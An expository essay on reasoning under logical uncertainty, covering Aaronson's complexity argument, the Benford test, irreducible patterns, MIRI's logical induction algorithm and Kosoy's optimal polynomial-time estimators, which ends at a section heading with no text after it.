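In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that any account of what someone knows must consider how much computation it takes to find the answer. The largest known prime at the time was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has nearly 13 million digits. Euclid proved that there is always a larger prime, so "the smallest prime above this one" describes a definite number, and a simple search would eventually find it. But nobody would say that mathematicians therefore knew a larger prime.

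Aaronson argues that knowing a number requires a method that provably produces its digits fast. Such a method exists for the largest known prime, but nobody had proved that searching for the next prime is fast. Similarly, people who can multiply know the answers to countless problems they have never seen, because they have a fast method for solving them. But they may not know the factors of a 600-digit number, even though the same rules determine those factors.

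Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, n. For a 100-digit input, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, and one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

This standard applies to a family of questions but not to a single digit of π, because some very short program just prints that digit. One could therefore judge a reasoner by its answers to an endless series of questions, as Garrabrant later did.

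### Christiano's partial constraints

In June 2014 MIRI released Christiano's report "Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics". It proposed a feasible algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them on observations. The main difficulty was relaxing logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner without losing useful inferences. Christiano addressed this by enforcing a logical constraint only after the reasoner has found it.

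Suppose an agent is thinking about a large number n. It gives "n is a multiple of 13" a credence of 1/13, or about 0.08. It gives "n is a multiple of 1,001" a credence of 0.10, because of a hint from someone who has seen n. It then works out that 1,001 = 77 × 13, so every multiple of 1,001 is a multiple of 13. The agent now has to change its credences so that the second sentence is no more probable than the first.

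The constraint has no effect before that calculation. The agent may already have noticed that each of the first fifty multiples of 1,001 is also a multiple of 13, which should count as evidence that the rest are too. Garrabrant and colleagues criticise proposals, including Christiano's, for leaving such cases open.

Christiano also treated mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations. For example, if a thousand calculators of different makes all show the same answer to a multiplication, the best explanation is that they all follow the rules of arithmetic. Their displays are then evidence about both the calculators and an abstract mathematical fact.

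### The Benford test

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Garrabrant noticed that researchers often changed the question by assuming logical omniscience and assigning probabilities only to sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Garrabrant wanted a program that would also assign probabilities to provable and disprovable sentences, and do so within a fixed time. If the answer to similar questions has been "yes" 25% of the time, the program should assign "yes" a probability of about 0.25.

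Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, turned this into a test. It uses numbers that grow extremely fast:

- 3↑3 means 3 × 3 × 3, which is 27.
- 3↑↑3 means 3 raised to the power 3↑3, which is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

Each further arrow repeats the previous operation. The nth question is whether the first digit of the number with n arrows is a 1. The answer is no for one and two arrows, where the first digits are 2 and 7. For three arrows, according to the paper, it is unlikely that anyone will ever know.

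Benford's law gives the share of powers of 3 that begin with each digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d). A number begins with 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below log₁₀(2), or about 0.301. Each extra factor of 3 adds the same irrational amount, about 0.477, to the logarithm, so the fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1. Six of the first twenty powers of 3, starting with 3 itself, begin with 1.

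A program passes the Benford test if it answers within the time limit and its answers approach log₁₀(2) as n grows. Nobody has proved that the powers in the test follow Benford's law. "Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test" describes this as likely and adds that another fast-growing sequence would also work.

A program that answers 0.301 to every question also passes, so the test is interesting only for a program that learns the figure. In a weaker version from Garrabrant, the program is told that only its answers to these questions will count. A strategy similar to Solomonoff's can pass that version, but it apparently fails when other questions about the same digits are asked in between, as with the question about "both or neither" of two numbers.

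### Irreducible patterns

Matching the overall frequency isn't always good enough. One third of all whole numbers are multiples of 3, but a program that gave each one a probability of 1/3 would do badly, because adding up a number's digits shows whether it is a multiple of 3. Similarly, 0.301 is the best answer only if no fast method can identify which of the numbers begin with a 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a set of sentences that meets this condition an irreducible pattern. The set must be infinite, and the standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, must prove or disprove each sentence in it. A program must also be able to recognise the members within the time limit. Then let any other fast program W select some of the sentences, and let r be the share of provable ones among the first m it selects. The pattern is irreducible with probability p if, for some constant c,

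|r − p| < c × K(W) × √(log log m) / √m

where K(W) is the length of W in bits. If c × K(W) is 10, r must be within about 0.15 of p after 10,000 sentences, and within about 0.016 after a million. The bound is looser for longer programs because there are many more of them, and some will pick out an unusual sample by luck.

The bound has this form because random coin tosses stay within it. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proves that if independent tosses with probability p decided which sentences were provable, the pattern would be irreducible with probability 1. It is a plausible assumption that the actual first digits also form an irreducible pattern, but proving it would require showing that no fast program can predict the digits better than chance.

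The generalised Benford test is stricter than the original because, on every irreducible pattern, the program's answers must approach that pattern's probability p. A program that always answers 0.301 fails, since other patterns have different probabilities.

### An algorithm that looks for a reference class

To judge a new sentence, the algorithm looks for a class of similar sentences with known answers, much as an insurer sets a driver's premium using the accident record of drivers of the same age. A class may be too broad, so the algorithm uses one program, X, to define a class containing the new sentence, and another, Y, to look for a part of that class where the frequency of true sentences is different.

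For sentence number N, the algorithm considers the probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1, and all suitable programs shorter than log N bits. For each pair X and Y, it goes through the earlier sentences that both accept and stops at the first one that a search for proofs has not settled in time. Stopping there keeps easy sentences from dominating the sample. If it has counted Q settled sentences and a share F of them are provable, the penalty for a proposed probability P is the larger of

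K(X) and |F − P| × √Q / (K(Y) × √(log log Q))

For each Y, the algorithm takes the X with the lowest penalty. The score of P is the highest of these penalties over all Y, and the algorithm returns the P with the lowest score.

Suppose X is 12 bits long and Y is 5 bits long, and that 30% of the million settled sentences they both accept are provable. For P = 0.5, the second quantity is 0.2 × 1,000 / (5 × 1.62), or about 25, which is also the penalty. For P = 0.3, the second quantity is 0 and the penalty is 12, the length of X. The penalty is also 12 for every other P within about 0.10 of 0.3, so this pair can't be used to choose between those values. With 100 million settled sentences, that margin shrinks to about 0.01.

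Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the algorithm passes the generalised test. Take an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognises it. If P is close to p, using Z as the reference class keeps the penalty below some constant C for every Y, because no Y picks out a part of the pattern with a very different frequency. Now suppose P stays at least some fixed distance from p, and let Y be Z. Any reference class longer than C bits has a penalty above C because of its length. For each of the finitely many shorter ones, the frequency within the pattern approaches p, so the gap between F and P doesn't close. Since √Q keeps growing, the penalty eventually exceeds C for these classes too, and the algorithm must choose a P close to p.

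The algorithm is too slow to be practical, as the paper acknowledges. If the basic time limit is T(N), the algorithm needs up to about T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N) steps, and T(N) may grow enormously fast. In the original test, a search of any practical length would settle only the questions for one and two arrows, both with the answer "no". To learn 0.301 from that sequence, the algorithm must first settle a great many questions that no physical computer could settle. The paper presents the result as a proof that the property is achievable.

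In their 2015 preprint, Garrabrant and colleagues also examine the chain of sentences formed by repeatedly adding two negations to a sentence A, such as "not not A" and "not not not not A", which all mean the same as A. The algorithm's answers along the chain approach 1 if A is provable and 0 if A is disprovable. If the axioms neither prove nor disprove A, nobody knows whether the answers converge. The preprint leaves open whether any program can pass the generalised test and also converge to a coherent set of probabilities along every such chain.

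### Frequencies and logical connections

The algorithm is good at frequencies but makes no attempt to satisfy the laws of probability in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues worked on logical connections separately in *Inductive Coherence*. Their criterion concerns a reasoner that revises its credences in stages, and lists of sentences that some program can write out in polynomial time. It has three conditions:

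- The credence in a contradiction approaches 0.
- If each sentence in a list provably implies the next, the credence in the nth sentence at stage n settles down to a limit.
- If exactly one of the nth sentences in three lists is provably true, for every n, their credences at stage n add up to a total that approaches 1.

On input n, a program f prints 0, prints 1 or runs forever. The reasoner's credences in the three sentences "f(n) prints 0", "f(n) prints 1" and "f(n) does neither" must eventually add up to nearly 1, even if running f(n) takes far longer than the reasoner has had.

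The third condition also applies to a list of theorems combined with two lists that contain only a contradiction. Exactly one sentence in each trio is true, and the credences in the contradictions approach 0, so the credence in the nth theorem must approach 1 as n grows, however fast the lengths of the proofs grow. This requirement is much stronger than convergence for each sentence separately. A version of Demski's prior that draws random programs satisfies the third condition.

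For the 10^n-th digit of π, inductive coherence requires the credences in the ten possible values to add up to nearly 1 as n grows. This doesn't lead to a credence of 0.10 for each value. A reasoner could meet the requirement by always assigning nearly all its credence to 7, provided that no logical pattern rules this out.

A third paper from the same group, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", extended the work on frequencies. Its algorithm uses the results of small computations to predict those of larger ones, with no limit on how late the answers arrive. Suppose a thousand questions in a row depend on the same unknown bit, and the answers come only at the end. A forecaster that guessed the bit correctly will score far better than one that sensibly assigned probability 0.5 each time, although it was lucky only once. The algorithm therefore scores forecasters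 on widely spaced, independent predictions. It converges to the best possible forecasts, but the bounds on how long this takes are very weak.

MIRI reported that the methods for handling frequencies did not seem to help with logical connections, or vice versa, and that the two solutions looked hard to reconcile. Later in 2016, logical induction handled both with a single algorithm.

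## Logical induction, 2016

The usual Dutch book test requires a reasoner to be certain of every theorem, because the bookie may compute without limit. In September 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, all at MIRI) proposed limiting the bookie to fast betting strategies. A reasoner passes their test if no such strategy can win unlimited amounts from it while risking only a limited amount, and they gave an algorithm that passes.

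"Logical Induction" also lists seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. Its algorithm is designed to have only two of them, computability and resistance to Dutch books, and the paper proves that ten more follow.

| Property | What it requires | Achieved? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computability | A program can work out the credences | Yes |
| Coherence in the limit | After unlimited thought, the credences obey the laws of probability | Yes |
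| Approximate coherence | Credences roughly respect logical relations before proofs settle the sentences | Yes |
| Statistical patterns | Without better information, credence matches how often similar claims are true | Yes |
| Calibration | About 80% of the claims with credence 0.8 are true | Yes |
| Non-dogmatism | No lasting certainty without a proof | Yes |
| Uniform non-dogmatism | Some credence in every consistent list of axioms a program can print | Yes |
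| Universal induction | Given enough time, predictions rival those of Solomonoff's prior | Yes |
| Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities behave sensibly | Yes |
| Introspection | The reasoner knows its own current credences | Yes |
| Self-trust | The reasoner expects its later credences to be more accurate | Yes |
| Resistance to Dutch books | Nobody can run one in practice | Yes |
| Gaifman condition | Checking every instance leads to certainty about the general claim | No |
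| Efficiency | The algorithm is fast enough to use | No |
| Decision rationality | Effort goes to the claims that matter for a decision | No |
| Impossible suppositions | Questions about what would follow from a falsehood get sensible answers | Unclear |
| Old evidence | A new theory gets credit for explaining known facts | Unclear |

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that readers may disagree about some of the first twelve, because several hold only in the limit or with errors that shrink slowly.

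### Theorems, prices and traders

The theory describes a market that runs forever, one day at a time. Each day, a program called the deductive process supplies it with a finite set of theorems, which includes all those from the day before. In the standard example, the set for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem appears eventually, but those with only long proofs appear late.

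The reasoner's credences are the market's prices. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and it must buy or sell shares at that price. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to filling in one column of a huge spreadsheet per day. Having the reasoner write its prices down separates what it believes now from what it could work out later. For example, most people can see at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to stop and count when there are twenty or thirty ones.

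A trader is a program that produces an order to buy and sell shares each day. The order can depend on all the prices so far, including that day's. One trader might compare the price of a sentence A with the price of "not not A", then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, trading as many shares of each as the difference in price. If the prices are 0.50 and 0.60, it trades a tenth of a share of each and gains one cent. This works whatever A means and whether or not A is true.

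A trader is efficient if the time it takes to write its order for day n is at most some polynomial in n.

The size of an order must also change continuously with the prices, because the market will contain sentences about itself, such as a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence today is below 0.50". If its price is below 0.50, the sentence is true and buyers gain; otherwise it is false and sellers gain. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 0.50 would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between.

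### When a trader exploits the market

A plausible world on day n assigns true or false to every sentence. It must obey the rules for *and*, *or* and *not*, and assign true to everything the deductive process has printed so far, but it need not be mathematically possible. Early on, the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and a 3 in some plausible worlds, because those rules alone don't exclude this. The deductive process removes such worlds as it prints more theorems.

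In each plausible world, a trader's net worth is its cash plus the value its shares would have if that world were real. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50, and a trader buys one share every day. The deductive process prints the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, all of which it loses in the worst plausible world. From day 10 the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader is ahead by 50 cents per share, or $5 on day 10 and $500 on day 1,000. Its losses never exceed $4.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

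A trader can also gain from sentences that no proof ever settles. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but can't settle either sentence alone, and the prices are 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once the process prints "A or B", the twenty shares together are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. A computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion is a logical inductor. The theory also works with other limits on the traders' running time. A stricter limit makes the criterion easier to satisfy but weakens its guarantees.

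### Pricing a digit that nobody can compute

Garrabrant and colleagues use the sentences "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7" as an example, where Ack is the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that Ack(3, 3) is 61 and Ack(4, 4) is far too large to write out in full. The sentences are easy to write down, but nobody knows a fast way to settle them. The simpler sentences "the nth digit of π is a 7" would not work, because a program can compute the nth digit in polynomial time. An efficient trader could therefore know the answer on day n and would force the price towards 1 or 0.

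Suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n stays at 0.15. A trader that sells a share receives 15 cents and pays $1 if the digit is a 7. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, the trader pays 10 cents a share on average and gains 5 cents. After selling a thousand shares, it will have received $150 and paid about $100.

The trader can't sell a share every day, because the digits take too long to settle. With a thousand unsettled shares, there may be a plausible world in which all thousand digits are 7s and the trader has lost $850. If the number of unsettled shares kept growing, the trader's possible losses would be unlimited, and it would not count as exploiting the market. It therefore sells one share, waits until the deductive process settles that digit, and then sells another.

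This trader may lose money at first on an unlucky run of digits, but over time its gains grow without limit. The price therefore can't stay at 0.15 or keep returning to it. The same argument rules out any other price a fixed distance above 0.10, and a similar argument with a trader that buys shares rules out prices a fixed distance below it, so the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach 0.10. Each individual sentence still ends up with a price near 1 or 0 after the deductive process settles it.

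This result assumes that the digits look random to any efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices. In any infinite sequence of digits that such a method selects, the share of 7s must be one in ten. Nobody has proved this for π. If a method could select digits that were 7s a fifth of the time, a trader could use it to profit by betting on 7 for those digits at a price of 0.10.

### Believing a pattern before the proofs arrive

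The second example is a program that prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input. Peano arithmetic can't prove this in general, but it can prove each case separately by tracing the program's run on that input. If the runs are so long that the proof for input n appears only on day 2^n, the proof for input 30 appears after about a billion days.

On day n, a trader checks the price of "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n". If it is below 0.95, the trader buys one share, waits for the proof, collects $1 and starts looking again. It never risks more than 95 cents and gains at least 5 cents each time. If the price on day n were below 0.95 infinitely often, this trader would exploit the market. The same argument works for any figure below 1, so the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach 1. From some point on, each sentence is priced close to 1 long before its proof appears.

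The theorem covers any list of provable sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time, however fast the proofs grow in length. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. Once enough of them had turned out to be correct, Hardy could reasonably trust the next ones before proving them.

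Traders enforce logical relations in much the same way. For each input, exactly one of "prints 0", "prints 1" and "prints 2" is true. If their prices are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and will have to pay out exactly $1. The sum of the three prices on day n must therefore approach 1 as n grows. The individual prices may still move in response to other patterns, for example if the program usually prints 2 when some other program prints 17.

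A logical inductor assigns a price near 0.10 to each of the ten possible values of a distant digit of π, since each value occurs about a tenth of the time. The ten prices add up to nearly 1 because exactly one of the values must be correct.

### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm simulates traders and chooses prices at which they can't make much money. Suppose there is one trader and one sentence, and the trader buys 2 × (0.6 − p) shares of the sentence at price p, where a negative number means that it sells. If the algorithm sets the price at 0.6, the trader does nothing. Another trader might buy one share at any price. The algorithm can't stop it from buying, but it can set the price at 1, where the trader can't profit because a share is worth at most $1.

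For many sentences at once, a rule can adjust each price by adding the number of shares that the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracting the number that it would sell. If the result is below 0 or above 1, the rule uses 0 or 1 instead. The rule is continuous because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. Since it also keeps every price between 0 and 1, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world.

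The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. These gains add up to less than $1 over all days, so this trader never exploits the market.

The algorithm has to resist every efficient trader at once, and some of them risk unlimited losses, so it gives each trader a budget. It scales down any order that could push the trader's losses past a fixed amount in some plausible world. If a trader with a $5 budget has already lost $4 in some plausible world, and today's order could lose another $2 there, the algorithm halves the order. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a large enough budget never affects its orders.

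The algorithm then combines the traders into one. It goes through a list of all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, which covers every efficient trader. On day n, it includes the first n traders on the list, each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Trader number k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the combined trader can lose at most $2. If trader number 10 with a budget of $5 makes $1 million, its weight of 1/32,768 means it adds about $31 to the combined trader's gains. If its gains grow without limit, so do the combined trader's.

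Each day the algorithm works out the combined trader's order and finds prices at which that order gains almost nothing. The combined trader's total gain stays below $1, so it doesn't exploit the market. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the combined trader would too, so no efficient trader does.

In a reply to Yuan's essay, Oscar Cunningham calls the combined trader a "super-bookie" and notes that it is computable but not efficient. The algorithm can still simulate it, because the criterion limits the traders' computing time but not the market's.

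The algorithm contains no special rules about numbers. The deductive process might as well give it a list of codes, such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true", in which the traders find patterns. A trader can improve the market by removing a single inconsistency between prices, without predicting which sentences are true, whereas each program in Solomonoff's mixture has to predict the data.

### Convergence and coherence

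If the price of a sentence fell below 0.40 and rose above 0.60 infinitely often, a trader could gain at least 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high, without ever holding more than one share. Every price must therefore converge to a limit. This prevents the endless swings that can affect an agent that keeps conditioning on new theorems.

The limiting prices are coherent. Suppose A is a theorem, but its price settles at 0.90. Once the deductive process has printed A, a trader can buy a share every day and gain about 10 cents each time without risk. Or suppose A and B can't both be true and each has a limiting price of 0.30, but "A or B" has a limiting price of 0.50. Once the process has shown that A and B exclude each other, a trader can buy "A or B" and sell A and B, taking in 10 cents, and the payouts cancel in every plausible world.

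Demski's 2012 prior is also coherent in the limit, so the main advance of logical induction is in the probabilities it assigns to sentences before anyone proves or refutes them.

### Calibration when the answers arrive late

If the market prices many sentences near 0.80, about 80% of them should ideally be true. Garrabrant and colleagues show with an example why even a good reasoner may not achieve this every day. They divide a list of sentences into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a block are true if one distant digit of π is even, and false if it is odd.

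A reasoner that can't compute the digits should give every sentence a credence of 0.5. If the 1,000 sentences in one block are all true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the 10,000 sentences in the next block are all false, at most 10% of the first 11,111 are true. The reasoner's record will therefore look bad nearly all the time, even though it had no better option.

Under the calibration theorem, if the frequency of truth among sentences priced near 0.80 settles down, it settles near 80%. If it never settles, it still returns to about 80% infinitely often. The argument is that a trader could profit from any lasting gap between price and frequency.

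Calibration alone is a weak test. If too few of the claims a reasoner rated at 80% were true, it could improve its record by assigning 80% to claims it knew were true. "Logical Induction" also proves that no efficient method can find a group of sentences on which the prices are consistently too high or too low, if each answer is available before the next prediction.

### Doubt about unproved claims

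Suppose the axioms do not refute A, but the price of A approaches 0. A trader with $1 can buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on forever, without spending more than $1 in total. Since the axioms don't refute A, there is always a plausible world in which A is true and each share is worth $1. The trader's possible gains have no limit, so it exploits the market even if nobody ever proves A and no share ever pays out. The price of A must therefore stay above some positive number in the long run. By the same reasoning, the price of a sentence that the axioms don't prove cannot approach 1.

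A stronger version covers infinite lists of axioms. For example, if the axioms of ZFC set theory are consistent, a logical inductor that starts from pure logic ends up giving positive probability to all of them being true together.

These results concern only the limit. On any particular day, the market may assign probability 1 to a statement that hasn't been proved, as long as it eventually corrects any mistake.

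The domination theorem extends the idea to observations. New sentences b1, b2, b3 and so on, which the axioms don't mention, each stand for one bit of data. A trader can approximate Solomonoff's prior from below and buy any string of bits priced too far below it. The limiting price of a string is therefore at least a fixed fraction of its probability under that prior. A single market could learn from both proofs and data, although no program can compute the limiting prices exactly.

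Conditional prices also form a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms, but dividing early prices can give a probability above 1. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine that on day 17 "A and B" is priced at 0.12 and B at 0.01. Dividing the first price by the second would give A a probability of 12 conditional on B, so their definition caps conditional probabilities at 1.

### Beliefs about itself

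Because a program computes the prices, arithmetic can express and prove statements about them, such as "the price of A on day n is above 0.70". Traders can profit if the market repeatedly misprices such statements, so its prices for them become accurate over time, except when the price of A is very close to the threshold, here 0.70.

This exception allows it to handle paradoxes. For each day n, take a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.80". If the price is clearly below 0.80, the sentence is true and buyers gain at least 20 cents. If the price is clearly above, the sentence is false and sellers gain at least 80 cents. The price must therefore approach 0.80. It ends up so close that traders, whose orders can't change abruptly, can't exploit which side it is on. By any efficient test, the sentence appears about 80% likely to be true.

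In 2013 Christiano and his co-authors found a function that gave such sentences similar probabilities, but no way to compute or approximate it. The logical induction algorithm reaches these values by computation.

The market's current prices also come to match its expected future prices. If A's price were 0.50 today and its expected price next month were 0.70, a trader could profit by buying now and selling then. Roughly, given that its later price for A will be above 0.95, the market's current probability for A is at least 0.95. A logical inductor can expect its later beliefs to be accurate, except for those about paradoxical sentences, even though an agent that relies on proof can't establish in general that whatever it will prove is true.

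If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can prove that no proof up to a given length ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many such proofs to check. For any computable function f, even the Ackermann function, the market therefore assigns a price on day n that approaches 1, as n grows, to the claim that no proof of at most f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction. But the price of the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

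Goldbach's conjecture might behave in the same way. If it is true but Peano arithmetic can't prove it, its probability will never approach 1, however many even numbers anyone checks. This violates the Gaifman condition, which no computable method can satisfy without giving up other properties.

### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm's running time as "abysmal". To test one list of prices, the algorithm checks every combination of true and false for the sentences in the combined order. For a hundred sentences, there are about 10^30 combinations to check per list, and about 10^200 lists to try even if prices are whole numbers of cents.

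The proof does limit how much any one trader can gain against this algorithm. Trader number k with budget b always makes less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. If the trader in the provable-pattern example is number 10 and has a budget of $1, its limit is $6,144. It gains at least 5 cents per purchase, so it will buy fewer than 123,000 sentences.

But the trader may have to wait until day 2^n for one proof before it can buy again, so even a few purchases can take a very long time. Realistic traders also come much later in the list. If the list puts shorter programs first, a 100-bit program may be around number 10^30. It would not start trading until day 10^30, with a weight of about 2^(−10^30).

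No program can compute in general how long it will take a theorem's price to come close to 1. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any figure below 1, a day after which the price would stay above that figure if the sentence were a theorem. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while also checking whether, for some figure, the price was at or below it after the computed day. If the sentence were a theorem, the first search would find a proof. Otherwise, its limiting price would be below 1, so the second search would eventually find a price that was too low. The two searches together would decide whether an arbitrary sentence is a theorem, which no program can do.

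### A single sentence on a given day

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if someone sets all its market prices to 0 on day 23, or for the first trillion days. This leaves their criterion open to much the same objection they raise against theories that guarantee only coherence in the limit.

Their criterion requires more than that. It applies to infinitely many sentences while they are still unproved, and nearly all of the reasoner's prices for them must be good. But any finite number of those prices can be bad, so the criterion doesn't restrict what a reasoner believes today about the 10^100th digit of π, which is the question Yuan starts with. This seems to be its most serious weakness for anyone who has to place a bet.

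The criterion allows arbitrary early prices, and the particular algorithm's early prices are also arbitrary. On day 1 the combined trader contains only one program. The algorithm assigns a price of 0 to every sentence missing from the combined trader's order, so it may price both a sentence and its negation at 0. The patterns it learns first depend on the arbitrary order in which the traders are listed.

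Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". They compare their theory with Solomonoff's, which nobody can run either but helped explain why combining many simple predictors works well. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), calls the criterion a "partial solution" that covers part of what good reasoning about logic involves.

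That is a reasonable defence of the criterion as a theory. It shows that a single program can have all the properties in the first part of the table, which nobody had shown before. But it doesn't make the guarantees more useful to a reasoner with a deadline.

### Analogies and the choice of what to think about

Users can't direct the algorithm towards sentences related to a question that interests them, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It also doesn't weigh the effort of a calculation against its benefit, which Savage had asked for in 1967. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program could decide what to compute and consult a logical inductor about which facts are likely to be related. They describe this idea as speculative.

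Corfield, commenting on Yuan's essay, thought this left out one of the most interesting parts of the subject, which is what gives mathematicians reason to believe a conjecture. Often the reason is an analogy. Euler found the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... by treating (sin x)/x as if it were a polynomial with infinitely many roots, a step that a theorem of Karl Weierstrass later justified.

Benson-Tilsen replied that logical inductors do detect some analogies. If a program can quickly write two lists of hard sentences, and the nth sentences of the two lists are usually both true or both false, the market will learn to give them similar prices, except where it has a better way to predict which pairs differ. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this interesting but doubted that many real analogies come as two lists matched item by item. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and added that if mathematicians'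 creative leaps follow some procedure that a fast program could imitate, a trader could use it too. The market's prices would then become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' guesses.

This answer is correct about the long run, but it depends on the list containing a successful trader, and it doesn't explain how that trader works or when it will start to matter. Euler also made his leap once, about one function, whereas the theorem covers infinite lists. Yuan replied that how people use analogies is probably a question for cognitive science, while the paper is about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power should think. The 2017 version accepts a related criticism, that it is hard to see how the algorithm arrives at a particular change in its beliefs.

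### False suppositions and old evidence

In 1993 a mathematician could have explained what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, such as the existence of elliptic curves without a property called modularity. Now that the theorem has been proved, we can derive any statement from its negation by logic alone, including 1 = 2. The mathematician's answer is more informative, and an agent comparing its possible actions needs that kind of answer about what its own program would do.

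Before the deductive process proves a theorem, a logical inductor can give the theorem's negation a positive price, so it can also have conditional prices for what would follow if the negation were true. Garrabrant and colleagues expect these conditional prices to be reasonable if the proof takes a long time to appear, but they have not proved this. The price of the negation approaches 0 in the limit, and the logical induction criterion may not usefully restrict prices conditional on it.

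The problem of old evidence is similar. A logical inductor can become more confident in a theory by discovering that the theory explains something already known, as Einstein did when he found that general relativity explained Mercury's orbit. But Einstein also had to invent the theory. The algorithm comes up with new ideas only by working through its list of all possible traders, which explains little about how a scientist finds a good hypothesis.

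Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a practical experiment that would take a small area of reasoning and a limited set of very fast traders, and use standard approximation methods to find nearly stable prices. They wrote that whether such a program would learn to respect logical patterns was an empirical question nobody had yet tested.

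## Bets, decisions and heuristic estimates after 2016

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, considers a bet on whether 7614829, the number on a passing car's licence plate, is prime. A friend offers 10 to 1 that it isn't, and neither person can test it in their head. By the prime number theorem, about 6.3% of numbers this size are prime. The number is odd, which doubles the chance, since only half of all numbers are odd but almost all primes are. It isn't a multiple of 3 or 5 either, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and then by 5/4, giving about 24%. (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%.) A $1 bet at these odds gains about $1.60 on average, so the bettor should accept, even though the number turns out to be 271 × 28,099 and the bet loses.

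The logical induction criterion can't explain why 24% was a good estimate, because it leaves any finite number of prices unrestricted. Kosoy and MacFie instead judge an estimation method by its average accuracy on many questions of the same kind.

### The best estimate for a given amount of computing

For any single question, some program prints the right answer, so MacFie starts with a set of questions, each with some probability of being asked. A method gives each question a number between 0 and 1 and receives a penalty, such as the squared difference between that number and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false).

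Suppose 24% of the numbers that pass the bettor's three checks are prime. Assigning each of them a probability of 0.24 gives an average penalty of 0.18, compared with 0.25 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.24 for a probability of 0. The best method for a given computing limit is the one with the lowest average penalty among those a program can carry out within that limit. A bettor with more time could try more divisors, and so could use a better method without any new information about the world.

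MacFie judges methods by their average performance across questions because judging them by their worst case would be useless. Answering 0.5 every time would then count as the best method for any problem that a program can't solve exactly.

Kosoy's theory, which Alexander Appel later helped to develop, sets the limit at polynomial time. An estimator P is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

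average squared error of P ≤ average squared error of Q + ε(k)

The variable k measures the size of the questions, and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of k. Kosoy proves that such estimators behave much like probabilities. Under certain conditions, they are well calibrated, their values for mutually exclusive claims add up, and dividing one value by another gives a good conditional estimate.

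The licence plate question is too easy to illustrate this theory. A computer can test whether a number is prime in polynomial time, so an optimal estimator would assign a value near 0 to the claim that 7,614,829 is prime. A harder question is whether the 250th digit of the smaller of two random 500-digit primes is even, given only their product. If no fast method can predict the answer better than chance, the best estimate is 0.5.

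Anyone can quickly produce solved examples of this harder question by choosing the primes first and then multiplying them. For problems with this property, Kosoy describes an estimator that is optimal under a somewhat different standard for how small the excess error must be. It runs every short program on a batch of solved examples for a limited time and uses the program with the lowest squared error. For other problems, Kosoy's general existence theorem relies on "advice", a short hint supplied from outside for each size of question. In the proof, the hint is the best short program, so the theorem gives no way to find it.

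### Accuracy and exploitation

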